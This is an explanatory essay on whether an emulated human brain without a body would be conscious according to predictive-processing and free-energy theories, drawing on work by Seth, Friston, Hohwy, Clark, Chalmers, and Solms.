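# Would an Emulated Brain Without a Body Be Conscious? What Predictive-Processing Theories Imply

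## Background: emulated brains, bodily signals and prediction

Whole-brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer closely enough to reproduce its activity. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether such a copy would be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be it. Some theories of consciousness raise a further difficulty because they tie experience to the body. The best known come from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, and Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. In these theories, feeling and selfhood arise from the brain's predictions about the body's heartbeat, breathing, temperature and blood chemistry. An emulation in a data centre may have none of these to predict.

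A complete emulation of a human brain could run without a body. If the copy is good, it has the original person's memories, vocabulary and habits of feeling, but it receives no signals from a heart or gut. By contrast, a small wheeled robot might have a battery gauge, a thermometer on its motors and a short program that predicts both readings a few minutes ahead. It drives to its charger before the battery runs low and slows down before the motors overheat. Its whole model of itself might consist of a dozen numbers, but it keeps a body in working order, which the emulation does not do. If regulating a body is what matters for experience, this simple robot has something that the emulated human brain lacks.

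### Copying a brain

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap. A simulation matches the outputs of the system it models, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The survey gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters here because the usual argument for a conscious emulation rests on its having the same internal causes as the brain, which matching behaviour alone would not establish.

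Nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation needs. The usual starting point is the connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, argue that this map is not enough to determine how the neurons behave. A synapse's effect depends on its molecules and the cell around it, and chemical signals in the surrounding tissue change that effect as the animal's state changes. The researchers want to learn how to translate molecular images into functional parameters. This would require recordings and images of the same pieces of tissue, and they report that no large enough dataset exists.

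By late 2026, brain mapping had got about as far as the fruit fly. In September, Google Research announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date (*A connectomics milestone*, 2026). The largest volume of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. But they derived it from magnetic resonance scans, which do not resolve single synapses, so it is not a copy of any particular person's brain.

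*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 simple spiking neurons built from the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. The researchers connected it to a simulated fly body without tuning anything. The virtual fly walked around obstacles to 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping each neuron's number of connections, the figure fell to 18 per cent. When they replayed the unshuffled network's leg commands with the fly's senses off, it fell to 2 per cent. So the wiring accounts for much of the behaviour, provided that the network keeps receiving sensory signals.

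The same experiment also exposed errors in the model. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that store odour memories. In the model, each of two test odours activated 68 per cent, and the activity continued after the input stopped. To get a realistic response, Minnick and colleagues had to reduce the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value. A copy of a human brain with similar errors would be a poor guide to what a brain does when its bodily signals stop.

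Lifelike behaviour does not rule such faults out. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) joined the connectome of a nematode worm to a model of a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked like a fly, but the team concluded that it taught them nothing about either animal. After the male fly map came out, videos of virtual fly brains playing computer games spread. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind them and found that most of what he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. "We have not uploaded flies," he wrote. An emulated human is further off still, so the argument about its consciousness has to start by supposing that somebody has built a faithful one.

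The body has had less attention in this literature than the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation must include the whole body or can isolate the brain. In *Everything and More* (2022), a sceptical paper on the prospects of emulation, Eric Mandelbaum considers the objection that minds depend on bodies, so a brain in a vat would not have a mind. He thinks this is a small obstacle at most, because anyone who could copy an entire brain could also supply it with stand-ins for perception and movement and some objects to interact with. This is a fair point about engineering, but these additions concern only what lies outside the skin, and the theories at issue here mostly concern what lies inside the body.

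### Perception as prediction

These theories belong to a family called predictive processing, which holds that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. As Seth explains in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), the brain has no direct access to the causes of these signals, so it must work back from the signals alone to a best estimate of what caused them.

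Suppose someone takes a milk carton out of the fridge, thinking it is full. The brain has a generative model of how hidden causes produce sensory signals. Here, the model links the amount of milk to the strain in the arm and the pressure on the fingers. The brain's estimate before the signals arrive, that the carton is full, is called the prior. The brain uses the prior and the model to predict a heavy pull. But the carton is light and shoots upwards. The difference between the predicted and actual pull is the prediction error. The brain uses this error to revise its estimate, and the revised estimate, that the carton is nearly empty, is called the posterior. According to predictive processing, the posterior is what the person perceives. It then becomes the prior for the next moment.

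How far the estimate moves depends on precision, the weight that the brain gives to a signal or to a prior. Statisticians define precision as the inverse of the variance, so a signal that varies widely has low precision. If the person's hand is numb with cold, the signals from it are vague and should shift the estimate only a little. If the person filled the carton a minute ago, the prior is firm and it takes a strong signal to overturn it. The brain also has to estimate precision from experience, and it can get this wrong. Seth notes that when the brain gives too little weight to prediction errors, its predictions can overwhelm the incoming signals, and the person hallucinates.

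The brain can also remove an error by changing the signal. Active inference means acting so that the predicted signals come about. On this account, to lift the carton, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already raised, and reflexes contract the muscles until the sensations match. The brain must meanwhile give less weight to signals that the arm is still low, or it would correct the prediction and the arm would not move. Actions can also test a prediction. Seth cites 2006 work by Josh Bongard and colleagues on a robot that had several competing models of its own body and picked the movements most likely to tell them apart.

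Friston's free energy principle extends the idea beyond brains and treats any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as minimising an upper bound on surprise. Surprise here means how improbable a state is for that kind of system, not a feeling. A fish out of water, for example, is in a surprising state. Predictive processing is narrower and easier to test, but in 2015 Seth judged that experiments had given only circumstantial support to its basics, and less to the extensions he was proposing.

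### Signals from inside the body

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition. Seth's *We Are Beast Machines* (Nautilus, 2021), an extract from his book *Being You*, mentions heartbeats, blood pressure, blood chemistry, tension in the stomach and the progress of breathing. In his view, these signals differ from sight and hearing because they all bear on how well the brain is keeping the body alive.

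Bodily signals reach the brain by three routes. The first is the vagus nerve, which links the brainstem with the heart, lungs and gut. Most of its fibres carry signals towards the brain and end in a group of cells low in the brainstem, the nucleus of the solitary tract. This nucleus also receives signals about blood pressure and oxygen from the large arteries of the neck. The second route is the spinal cord, where fibres from the organs, muscles and skin connect to neurons that send signals about pain, temperature and tissue damage to the brainstem and the thalamus, the brain's main relay station. The third is the blood, which carries hormones such as leptin, from fat tissue, and ghrelin, from an empty stomach. A few small brain regions lack the tight barrier that keeps most substances in the blood out of brain tissue, so neurons there can detect these substances directly. Neurons in the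 hypothalamus respond to the blood's temperature and saltiness, and cells in the brainstem respond to its acidity, which rises when carbon dioxide builds up.

This last route is a problem for an emulation because a wiring diagram does not include blood. To model a temperature-sensing neuron in the hypothalamus, a programmer has to supply a temperature. Fixing it at 37 degrees would not remove the signal, because the neuron would keep firing as if it were in a body at normal temperature. Cutting an emulation's bodily inputs therefore requires deciding what to do about the chemistry as well as the nerves.

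The brainstem, the hypothalamus and the insula use bodily signals in different ways. The brainstem runs fast reflexes, such as speeding up the heart within a few beats when a person stands up and blood pressure drops. The hypothalamus works over minutes to days, controlling body temperature, thirst, hunger and the release of many hormones. The insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain, receives bodily signals through the thalamus. Many researchers think that its rear part maps the body's condition and that its front part combines this map with emotion and circumstance. In Seth's account, much of the brain's prediction of the body happens in and around the insula.

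Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. About four-fifths of a human's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of the others are in the cortex, while the brainstem and hypothalamus together have well under one per cent. A model could therefore meet this definition without the brainstem and hypothalamus, the regions that do most to keep the body alive. A fair test of theories that make bodily regulation central to experience requires an emulation that includes both regions.

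### Why bodily prediction might come first

The idea that feeling starts in the body is old. William James proposed in 1884 that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body, so a person feels afraid because their heart is pounding, rather than the reverse. Among recent theorists, Antonio Damasio bases the self on the brain's mapping of the body's state, and Lisa Feldman Barrett treats emotions as interpretations that the brain builds from its predictions about the body.

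Seth's version borrows from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the name "essential variables" to the quantities an organism must keep within limits to live, such as body temperature, blood sugar and oxygen. Seth argues in Nautilus that the most basic reason for having a brain is to keep these variables in range. Prediction makes this control much more effective. An organism that looks for food before its blood sugar crashes is safer than one that waits. Physiologists call this adjustment in advance allostasis. If regulating the body is what brains are for, the brain's model of its own body is the primary one, and its model of the outside world developed to serve it.

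Seth uses the same reasoning to explain why emotions feel as they do. A cricketer can catch a ball without working out where it will land, by moving so that the angle of gaze to the ball keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The fielder's perception serves to control how the ball looks, and Seth suggests that the fielder experiences something like the ball's catchability. He thinks emotions are perceptions that serve to control the body's essential variables in a similar way. Someone afraid of an approaching bear has a faster heart and an urge to run, and experiences the situation as going badly. They do not perceive their heart as an object, as they would a cup on a desk. Seth also describes a vaguer experience of simply being alive, which he thinks lies beneath the emotions and is the basis of selfhood.

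This explains the difference between seeing a cup and being afraid, using mechanisms the theory already needed. It is less helpful when the body is missing, because knowing what brains evolved to do doesn't tell us what a copied brain could do without. In Nautilus, Seth writes that experiences of being oneself emerge from how the brain "predicts and controls the internal state of the body". A living animal's brain does both together, but an emulated brain could do one without the other.

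### Stored, running and regulating

The interoceptive self-model is the part of the generative model that represents and regulates the body. People use terms like this for three different things, which a heating controller can illustrate. When the power is off, the controller's program is still stored in memory. When the power is on but the thermometer is unplugged, the program may keep calculating that the room is at 19 degrees. When the power is on and both the thermometer and the boiler are connected, the controller heats the house.

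A self-model is *stored* if the brain's connections encode the body's regularities, such as its resting heart rate and how breathing alters it. It is *running* if the system is now using those connections to estimate a body's present state, rightly or wrongly. It is *regulating* if those estimates drive commands that change a body, and the results come back as new signals. Each state requires the one before it but not the one after it. A brain emulation saved to disk and never started would have only a stored self-model.

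Much of the dispute over emulations arises because theorists shift between these meanings of "self-model". One theorist may hold that a faithful emulation keeps its self-model because it copies the connections, while another may hold that it has lost the self-model because there is no body for the model to control. They could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about which kind of self-model is needed for experience.

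Five systems are enough to show the disagreements. A healthy human is the reference case. An emulation with a simulated body sends commands to that body and receives signals from it. An emulation with cut bodily inputs still receives sight, sound or text, but nothing from inside a body. A bodiless emulation has no real or simulated body, no senses and no means of acting. The simple embodied agent is a robot, like the one with the battery gauge, that uses a small predictive model to keep a few variables of its own body in range.

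| System | Signals from inside a body | Other senses | Body it controls | Self-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy human | Full range, from a living body | Yes | Living | Stored, running and regulating |
| Emulation with a simulated body | From a computed body | Yes | Computed | Stored and running; regulating, if a computed body counts |
| Emulation with cut bodily inputs | None | Sight, sound or text | None | Stored; running is an open question |
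| Bodiless emulation | None | None | None | Stored; running is an open question |
| Simple embodied agent | A few, such as charge and temperature | Few | Physical, not living | Stored, running and regulating, on a tiny scale |

The last column raises two questions. The first is whether an emulation without a body keeps the interoceptive self-model in the sense a given theory requires. It clearly keeps the stored model but regulates nothing, so the answer depends largely on whether a body model keeps running when no signals arrive, and whether running is enough. The second is whether these theories rank the emulation below the simple embodied agent. The robot has all three kinds of self-model, but so little of each that a theory would rank it first only if it gave a great deal of weight to regulation and very little to what the model contains.

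## The view that a model of the body is enough

An emulated brain has no heart, but it has everything the original brain had learned about its heart. On the most generous reading of predictive processing, that is enough for consciousness. On this view, people experience the brain's best estimate of what the heart is doing rather than the heart itself, and that estimate can exist without a heart.

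*On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated agent that had to identify its own emotions from its bodily signals. When the researchers gave it a strong prior that its body was in an unusual state, as some anxious people may have, it mistook its sadness for an illness and its panic for a heart attack. A person who made the same mistake might feel that their heart was failing while it beat normally, because of the faulty estimate and not the state of their heart.

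In another simulation, agents began without information about which bodily signals went with which emotions. Over a simulated childhood of hundreds of trials, they learned the links from combinations of arousal, pleasantness, behaviour and context. Agents exposed mostly to one emotion in childhood were still worse at recognising emotions after they had encountered the others. A brain would store these links largely in the strengths of its synapses. A faithful emulation would copy those strengths, so it would keep the effects of a childhood spent in a body.

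If experience depends on the brain's estimates, and those estimates depend on its generative model and present activity, then a machine that copies the model and reproduces the activity should have the same experience. The argument is weakest on present activity, because signals from the body help drive it in a living person. The self-model must also be running, so a copy saved to disk would experience nothing. On this view, a running self-model is enough, even if it doesn't regulate anything.

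### What active-inference models share

Whyte's co-authors on the paper include Friston, Seth and Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne. The group reviewed active-inference models of vision, attention, emotion and sleep, looking for assumptions about consciousness that all of them share. They found three, which together they call a minimal theory.

The most basic is that everything a brain does, consciously or not, serves to minimise free energy. For perception, the quantity is:

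*F* = *D*[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

Here *o* is the signal and *s* is the hidden cause the brain is trying to identify. *q*(*s*) is the brain's current estimate of the cause, *p*(*s* | *o*) is the best possible estimate given the signal, and *D* measures how far apart the two are. The last term, −ln *p*(*o*), is the surprise, which grows as the signal becomes less likely under the brain's model. Since *D* is never negative, *F* is never lower than the surprise.

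Suppose the brain puts the chance that the heart is racing at 10 per cent, and then a strong thump arrives from the chest. According to its model, the chance of such a thump is 80 per cent if the heart is racing and 20 per cent if it is calm. If the brain keeps its estimate at 10 per cent, the free energy, *F*, is 1.47. If it raises the estimate to 31 per cent, *F* falls to its minimum of 1.35, which equals the surprise. The calculation doesn't refer to an actual heart, so the result would be the same if somebody had produced the thump with an electrode on the nerve.

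Whyte and colleagues use a related quantity, expected free energy, for choosing actions. One part of it, risk, measures the gap between the signals that a course of action is likely to bring and the signals that the organism prefers. These preferences include bodily set points such as a normal temperature. The body therefore enters the foundations of the theory as a set of preferences in the model. An emulation would inherit these preferences, and it might still prefer a temperature of 37°C even without a body.

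Unconscious reflexes also minimise free energy, so free-energy minimisation alone cannot separate conscious systems from unconscious ones. Friston, Wanja Wiese and Allan Hobson speculated in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (2020) that further constraints on the generative model might do so. The minimal theory adds two commitments to free-energy minimisation. One concerns what people are conscious of, which Whyte and colleagues link to the states that the brain infers, whether of the world, the body or the brain itself. Any change in what someone experiences must involve a change in these estimates, although the estimates can change without affecting experience. Hunger and heartbeat are contents of experience in the same way as a cup on a desk. People experience an inferred heart rate, and this commitment does not require a heart that matches it.

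The other addition explains why some estimates are conscious and others are not. The brain makes many estimates on continuous scales, such as the pressure in an artery from one beat to the next, and reflexes can act on them directly. Planning requires discrete alternatives, such as whether or not I am about to faint. Whyte and colleagues propose that conscious access occurs where continuous estimates become discrete alternatives that can guide a choice. To be conscious, an estimate has to change slowly enough to outlast momentary fluctuations in the signal and be precise enough to tell the alternatives apart. It must be able to guide a choice, but it doesn't have to be guiding one at the time.

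That last detail fits a puzzling result. Seeing an image usually produces a large, late brainwave called the P3b when people have to report the image, but the wave shrinks or disappears when they do not. An earlier model by Whyte and others treated holding an image in mind for a report as an action the agent could choose. When the agent had no report to make, its simulated frontal activity fell and its P3b vanished, but its unused estimate of the image remained available for choice and strong enough to support a report.

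Whyte and colleagues count directing attention as an action, so even an emulation that cannot move or speak could make choices guided by its estimates. This helps the case that such an emulation could be conscious.

Whyte and colleagues regard the access condition as necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar neuronal architectures, and take no position on systems vastly different from us. It is unclear which group an emulation belongs to. Its architecture is closer to a human's than any animal's is, but it runs on computer chips, and they do not specify which kind of similarity counts. They kept the theory minimal to leave room for disagreement, which may be why Seth and Friston could both endorse it.

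Other summaries of this literature also leave out the body. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, reviewed work based on predictive processing and the free energy principle and concluded that the minimal components of conscious experience were the precision and complexity of the generative model. But this omission is weak evidence that the body is dispensable, because every person and animal in the underlying experiments had a living body.

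### The beautiful loop

Friston also co-authored a more ambitious proposal, *A beautiful loop* (Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, 2025), which tries to explain why a predictive system would be conscious at all and sets three conditions for consciousness.

One proposed condition for consciousness is that the system simulates a model of the world, which determines what it can know or act on. In *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, the cognitive scientist Ruben Laukkonen says this model covers everything a person is aware of, including their body, memories and sense of being a subject.

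Another condition is that inferences compete to enter this model. The inferences that enter are precise, fit with what the model already contains and reduce uncertainty over the long term. For example, a faint noise from the kitchen is more likely to be heard as a cat if the model already includes a cat.

Epistemic depth is the condition that gives the theory its name. The system feeds its finished world model back into the process that produced it, so its estimates include the fact that it has a world model. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the way people hear their own voices. Laukkonen uses this loop to explain the sense of knowing that one knows. To express the loop mathematically, he and his co-authors propose a hyper-model, an extra layer of inference that tracks and adjusts how much precision the system gives to signals at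 every other layer.

The paper's abstract doesn't mention a body in any of these conditions. In his interview, Laukkonen mentions the body as one of the contents of the world model. He also says that brains predict in order to keep a person alive and regulate their internal state, but he doesn't make this regulation a condition of consciousness. He doesn't seem to think that only organisms could have the loop, since he suspects that a fully general artificial intelligence may need a hyper-model, and perhaps consciousness with it. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he co-wrote, discusses epistemic depth as a possible way to stop parts of an AI system from committing too strongly to a narrow objective.

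This doesn't establish that the emulation would be conscious, for two reasons. First, Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, read the three conditions as jointly necessary, so a system that fails one of them is not conscious, but a system that meets all three might still lack something else. Second, the evidence for the loop comes from living brains that lose consciousness. Laukkonen cites meditators who can briefly bring about a cessation of consciousness, during which activity in different brain regions becomes less correlated, and he reports the same finding under anaesthetics such as propofol. This suggests that consciousness needs widespread sharing of information in the brain, but it doesn't test whether consciousness needs a body, because the body was there throughout.

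To reproduce the loop, an emulation must also copy the systems that set precision. Whyte and colleagues associate the precision of messages between levels of the model with acetylcholine, and the precision of the model's predictions about what comes next with noradrenaline. Most of the noradrenaline in the cortex comes from a small group of cells in the brainstem. An emulation made only from the wiring of the cortex might therefore have most of the world model but lack the systems that set its precision. It could then fail to achieve epistemic depth for reasons unrelated to its missing body.

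### Behind the sensory boundary

Hohwy has argued more directly that the mind stops at the edge of the nervous system. In *The Self-Evidencing Brain* (2016), he starts with a common circle in reasoning. A burglar explains the footprints under the window, and the footprints are the evidence for the burglar. Similarly, the brain's model explains its sensory signals, and those signals are the brain's only evidence for the model. By predicting the signals well, the brain gathers evidence for its own model, which Hohwy calls self-evidencing.

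The brain infers causes from the evidence that reaches it, so there must be a boundary between that evidence and its causes. Hohwy puts this boundary where signals come in from the eyes, ears, skin and internal organs, and where commands for movement go out, mainly in the spinal cord. Everything beyond it is hidden from the brain, including the heart, which the brain has to infer just as it infers a chair across the room.

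If Hohwy is right, two brains with the same model and the same signals have the same mind, whatever produces the signals. He accepts that a brain therefore can't rule out that an evil demon is feeding it false signals. But an emulation whose bodily inputs have been cut receives different signals from a brain in a body, so its mind might differ even if Hohwy puts the mind's boundary in the right place. His argument puts the heart outside the mind, but it doesn't show that the mind could do without the heart's signals.

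Andy Clark, a philosopher who helped popularise predictive processing, agrees that brains predict but denies that minds are confined to the skull. In *Busting Out* (2017), he argues that we often use our senses to control an action, without needing to build a detailed inner picture. A cricketer, for example, can catch a ball by running so that it keeps rising in view. This depends on a loop through the eyes, the legs and the ball, and Clark thinks such loops can be part of the mind's machinery. The same reasoning could apply inside the body. The brainstem may not need a detailed model of the circulation to correct a drop in blood pressure, because it can keep adjusting the heart until the pressure signal recovers.

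Hohwy answers that quick methods depend on a richer model. A fielder has to know when the method will work and when to abandon it, for example because a teammate is closer to the ball. To judge this, the brain uses its model, behind the boundary, to estimate how much weight to give each signal in different circumstances. The running legs help cause the catch, but the brain still learns about them only through signals.

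The mathematics of the free energy principle does not settle where the boundary lies. In *The inner screen model of consciousness*, another paper Friston co-authored, Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues (2023) write that modellers can find Markov blankets around any part of a brain, from pieces of a neuron to large networks. A Markov blanket is the set of states that separates a system's inside from its outside and carries all influence between them. They add that a system's blanket can move over time. The principle also applies to whole organisms, so it supports a boundary at the skin as much as one at the spinal cord. Hohwy's choice of boundary therefore rests on his claim about where the brain's evidence arrives.

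Clark and Hohwy may be closer on consciousness than their dispute suggests. In *Spreading the Joy?* (2009), Clark concluded that the machinery of conscious experience is probably all in the head, even though he thinks the machinery of thought often is not. He suggested that experience may depend on exchanges between neurons that are too fast for the rest of the body to take part in. If so, an emulation without a body could lose some of its skills and still be conscious.

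### From a brain to a computer

These arguments would apply equally to a living brain in a vat. To extend them to an emulation, a defender of this view must also accept computational functionalism, the claim that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth and Laukkonen, point out that predictive-processing theories can include this claim but need not. Someone could accept that experience is the brain's best estimate and still think that only a living, self-maintaining organism can make estimates of the right kind.

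Chandaria and colleagues divide computational functionalism into three contestable claims: that a computer could in principle simulate the brain's relevant dynamics, that real hardware could do so in practice, and that the simulation would preserve the organisation on which mental states depend. If we assume that a faithful emulation exists, we grant the first two claims, at least for the activity it reproduces, but the third remains open.

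David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, has given the best-known argument for this view. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour would not change. If their experience faded along the way, they would at some stage sincerely describe vivid colours while experiencing them only faintly. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experience.

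This supports only part of the defender's view. At the end of the procedure, the person has a brain made of chips in a living body, with a heart that still sends signals. Removing the body changes the activity in the brain, so Chalmers's principle no longer guarantees that the experience stays the same. Computational functionalism can justify replacing cells with chips, but removing the body depends on the claim that the brain's estimates of the body are enough.

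Ma and Kanai raise another difficulty, which is that a functionalist needs a machine that really contains estimates, not just states that a researcher could describe as estimates. They propose that the relevant property should not depend on what anyone calls the system's variables, and should show up in how the system responds to interference. A lookup table that stores the right answers fails because disturbing it reveals nothing like the original mechanism. An emulation should do much better, since changing one simulated neuron would affect the others as it would in a brain. But Ma and Kanai consider it an open question whether the beautiful loop theory's belief variables belong to the system or to the modeller. This is awkward for a body model with no body. Simulated neurons in the insula would influence one another whatever anyone called them, but it is harder to say what makes their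 activity an estimate of a heartbeat when there is no heart.

If its defenders can meet these difficulties, the view gives fairly definite answers. An emulation with a simulated body would be conscious and have ordinary bodily feelings, because its body model would receive the usual signals. An emulation with its bodily inputs cut would also be conscious, since it could still see, hear or read, and its estimates could still guide its choices. Whether it felt hungry or calm would depend on whether its body model still produced estimates that met the access condition. Even a bodiless emulation could be conscious, perhaps in something like a dream, if its internal activity stayed organised enough.

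The defender still has to decide what would happen if the body model stopped while the rest of the emulation kept working. On the minimal theory alone, the emulation could still be conscious of a sentence or a sum, since any estimate that meets the access condition is enough, whether or not it is about the body. But Seth writes in his *Nautilus* essay that the experience of being alive lies beneath all other experiences of being a self. A defender who agrees with him needs the bodily estimates to keep running for the emulation to have a self at all, while one who disagrees doesn't need a body model.

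## The view that experience depends on regulating a body

Other theorists doubt that running the estimates would be enough. On the way to a transplant, a machine can keep a donated heart beating by pumping warm blood through its vessels, but the heart isn't keeping anyone alive. An emulated brain's model of its body might be in a similar position. In the original person, the model helped to keep temperature, blood sugar and blood pressure within safe limits. Without a body, the model may still run, but its calculations can't help or harm one. If feeling is how an organism experiences its body going well or badly, the emulation has lost what its feelings were about, and perhaps the feelings too.

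Seth developed this case between 2013 and 2018. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, published a more ambitious version with Friston. The two versions differ on how much of experience depends on regulation. If only emotion does, an emulation without a body could still see and think, but if all experience rests on feeling, the emulation might have no experience at all.

### From sensing the body to controlling it

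Seth began with a theory of emotion, proposing in *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and the embodied self* (Seth, 2013) that feelings arise from the brain's models of what causes signals from inside the body. Older "appraisal" theories held that a person notices a bodily change and then interprets it, so a pounding heart becomes fear on a cliff edge and excitement at a concert. Seth replaced these two stages with many layers of prediction, some about the heartbeat and others about the cliff. Sel noted in *Predictive codes of interoception, emotion, and the self* (Sel, 2014) that, on this view, the brain can also use active inference on the body, changing it to fit the predictions.

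Seth used hunger as an example in 2015. When blood sugar falls, the body's signals no longer match what the brain expects, so the brain revises its estimate of the body's state and the person feels hungry. But staying hungry is also unexpected, so further errors arise higher in the model, where predictions about the body are combined with predictions about sights and actions. The brain can remove these errors by making the body burn its fat stores or by getting the person to find food and eat it. Which response comes first depends on the precision the brain gives to each error. If the brain came to expect low blood sugar, the errors would shrink and the person might stop looking for food. Seth suggested that this might help explain some eating disorders.

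Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, wrote that the brain's models of the body should be "geared towards control or regulation of physiological variables" rather than towards representing the body accurately. Suppose a person's temperature is 39°C and the brain predicts 37°C. If the brain revised its prediction to 39°C, the error would disappear but the person would go on overheating. If the brain keeps predicting 37°C, the error persists and drives reflexes such as sweating until the temperature falls. The prediction works like the setting on a thermostat. Seth and Friston apply the same idea to blushing, in which the brain predicts the sensations of a flushed face and reflexes widen the blood vessels until the prediction comes true.

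Seth and Friston contrast this with actions meant to find something out. People move their eyes to learn what is in front of them, but nobody would want to raise their blood pressure to a dangerous level just to see whether it came down again. Still, they think control and accuracy go together, because a brain needs a good model of the body to regulate it well. They acknowledged there was no direct evidence for or against predictions of this kind. Their case rested mainly on the assumption that the brain perceives the body much as it perceives the world.

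An emulation with its bodily inputs cut would inherit the prediction of a 37-degree body temperature, and it might still send the commands that used to cause sweating. But it would have no skin to sweat and would get no new reading to show whether the commands had worked. The prediction was a set point because of its effect on a body, just as a dial sets a room's temperature only if it is connected to a boiler. This is the best reason to think that the emulation would have lost the function of its body model as well as some of its inputs.

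### Why fear feels bad and a cup looks round

Seth uses the difference between control and discovery to explain why emotions and sights feel so different. In his *Nautilus* essay, he argues that the character of an experience depends on the type of prediction as well as its target. When someone looks at a cup, their brain predicts that they would see the handle if they turned the cup and the coffee if they leaned over it. Seth proposed in 2015 that a thing seems real and present when the brain makes many such conditional predictions about it. By contrast, some people with synaesthesia see colours when they read black letters, but the colours do not seem to belong to the world, perhaps because the brain makes few predictions about how they would change.

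Emotions also involve conditional predictions, but these concern what different actions would do to the body. When someone faces a bear, their brain predicts one outcome for their body if they run and another if they stay. These predictions are about how well the person is likely to fare, not the shape or location of anything, and on Seth's account this is why fear feels bad.

Seth and Tsakiris (2018), in *Being a beast machine*, extended this account from emotion to the self. They used the term instrumental interoceptive inference for predicting the body in order to control it. They wanted to explain why people do not experience their own living body from within as they would an object, and why the self seems so stable over time. The first is explained in the same way as emotion. Regulation also helps explain the stability, since a brain that expects a steady temperature and acts to keep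 it steady will seldom detect much change.

The title refers to Descartes, who thought that animals were unfeeling "beast machines" and that humans differed by having minds. Seth and Tsakiris argue instead that people experience themselves as embodied selves because they too are "beast machines" with bodies to regulate. The summary points that Bownds (2018) reproduced in *Being a Beast Machine* also describe predictive perception as a generalisation from the need to regulate the body's physiology.

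This explains well how feelings differ from sights, but it starts from the fact that people experience both. A thermostat also has a set point, and its room can be too cold, but few people think that a thermostat feels anything. Seth's 2015 paper includes the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a constant speed without any explicit model of the engine. So he cannot think that regulation alone makes an experience. Seth and Friston listed what makes a bodily prediction conscious among the questions still to answer.

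Sleep raises the same problem. In *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026), Ignacio Cea points out that the nervous system goes on regulating the body in advance of need during dreamless sleep. If regulation were enough to produce the feeling of being a body, people should have that feeling then too. Cea suggests that conscious regulation might also require the brain to adjust the precision of bodily prediction errors from moment to moment to suit the situation, and to have a model of itself that extends into the future and covers alternative courses of action. An emulation would probably keep this self-model, because the connections that store it would be copied. But without bodily inputs, the emulation would have no new bodily errors to weigh.

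### Solms and Friston's conditions for feeling

In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) try to explain why there is anything it is like to be an organism, and they claim to have found "sufficient conditions for attributing feeling to being". They argue that the basic form of consciousness is affect, which means feelings such as hunger, fear and pleasure. Seeing and thinking, in their view, are unconscious in themselves and become conscious only when arousal from the upper brainstem activates them. They think feeling makes the other contents of experience conscious, whereas Whyte and colleagues' minimal theory treats hunger as one content among many.

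Their argument runs as follows:

1. A living thing resists falling apart. To do this it must keep a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and act as if it had a model of what lies outside.
2. It must stay in certain preferred states, such as a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5 degrees. These states give it values, because leaving them threatens its survival.
3. Its free energy reflects how much work it has to do to get back to those states, so it must keep track of its own free energy.
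4. From the organism's own point of view, this self-monitoring is affect. Moving away from a preferred state feels bad, moving back feels good, and on arrival the feeling stops.
5. Affect becomes conscious feeling when the organism also adjusts the precision of its prediction errors as circumstances change, and uses the result to choose what to do.

The fifth step comes from the mathematics. For the simplified case that Solms and Friston use, and with a constant left out, free energy is:

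*F* = ½(*ω* *e*² − ln *ω*)

Here *e* is the prediction error and *ω* is its precision. Suppose the brain predicts a temperature of 37 degrees, the signal is 38, and the precision is 4. The free energy is then 1.31. If sweating brings the temperature down to 37.7, the free energy falls to 0.29. The brain could also reduce the error by revising its prediction, but for core temperature that would be dangerous. A third option is to lower the precision. If it drops from 4 to 1, the free energy falls to 0.5 even though the temperature is still 38.

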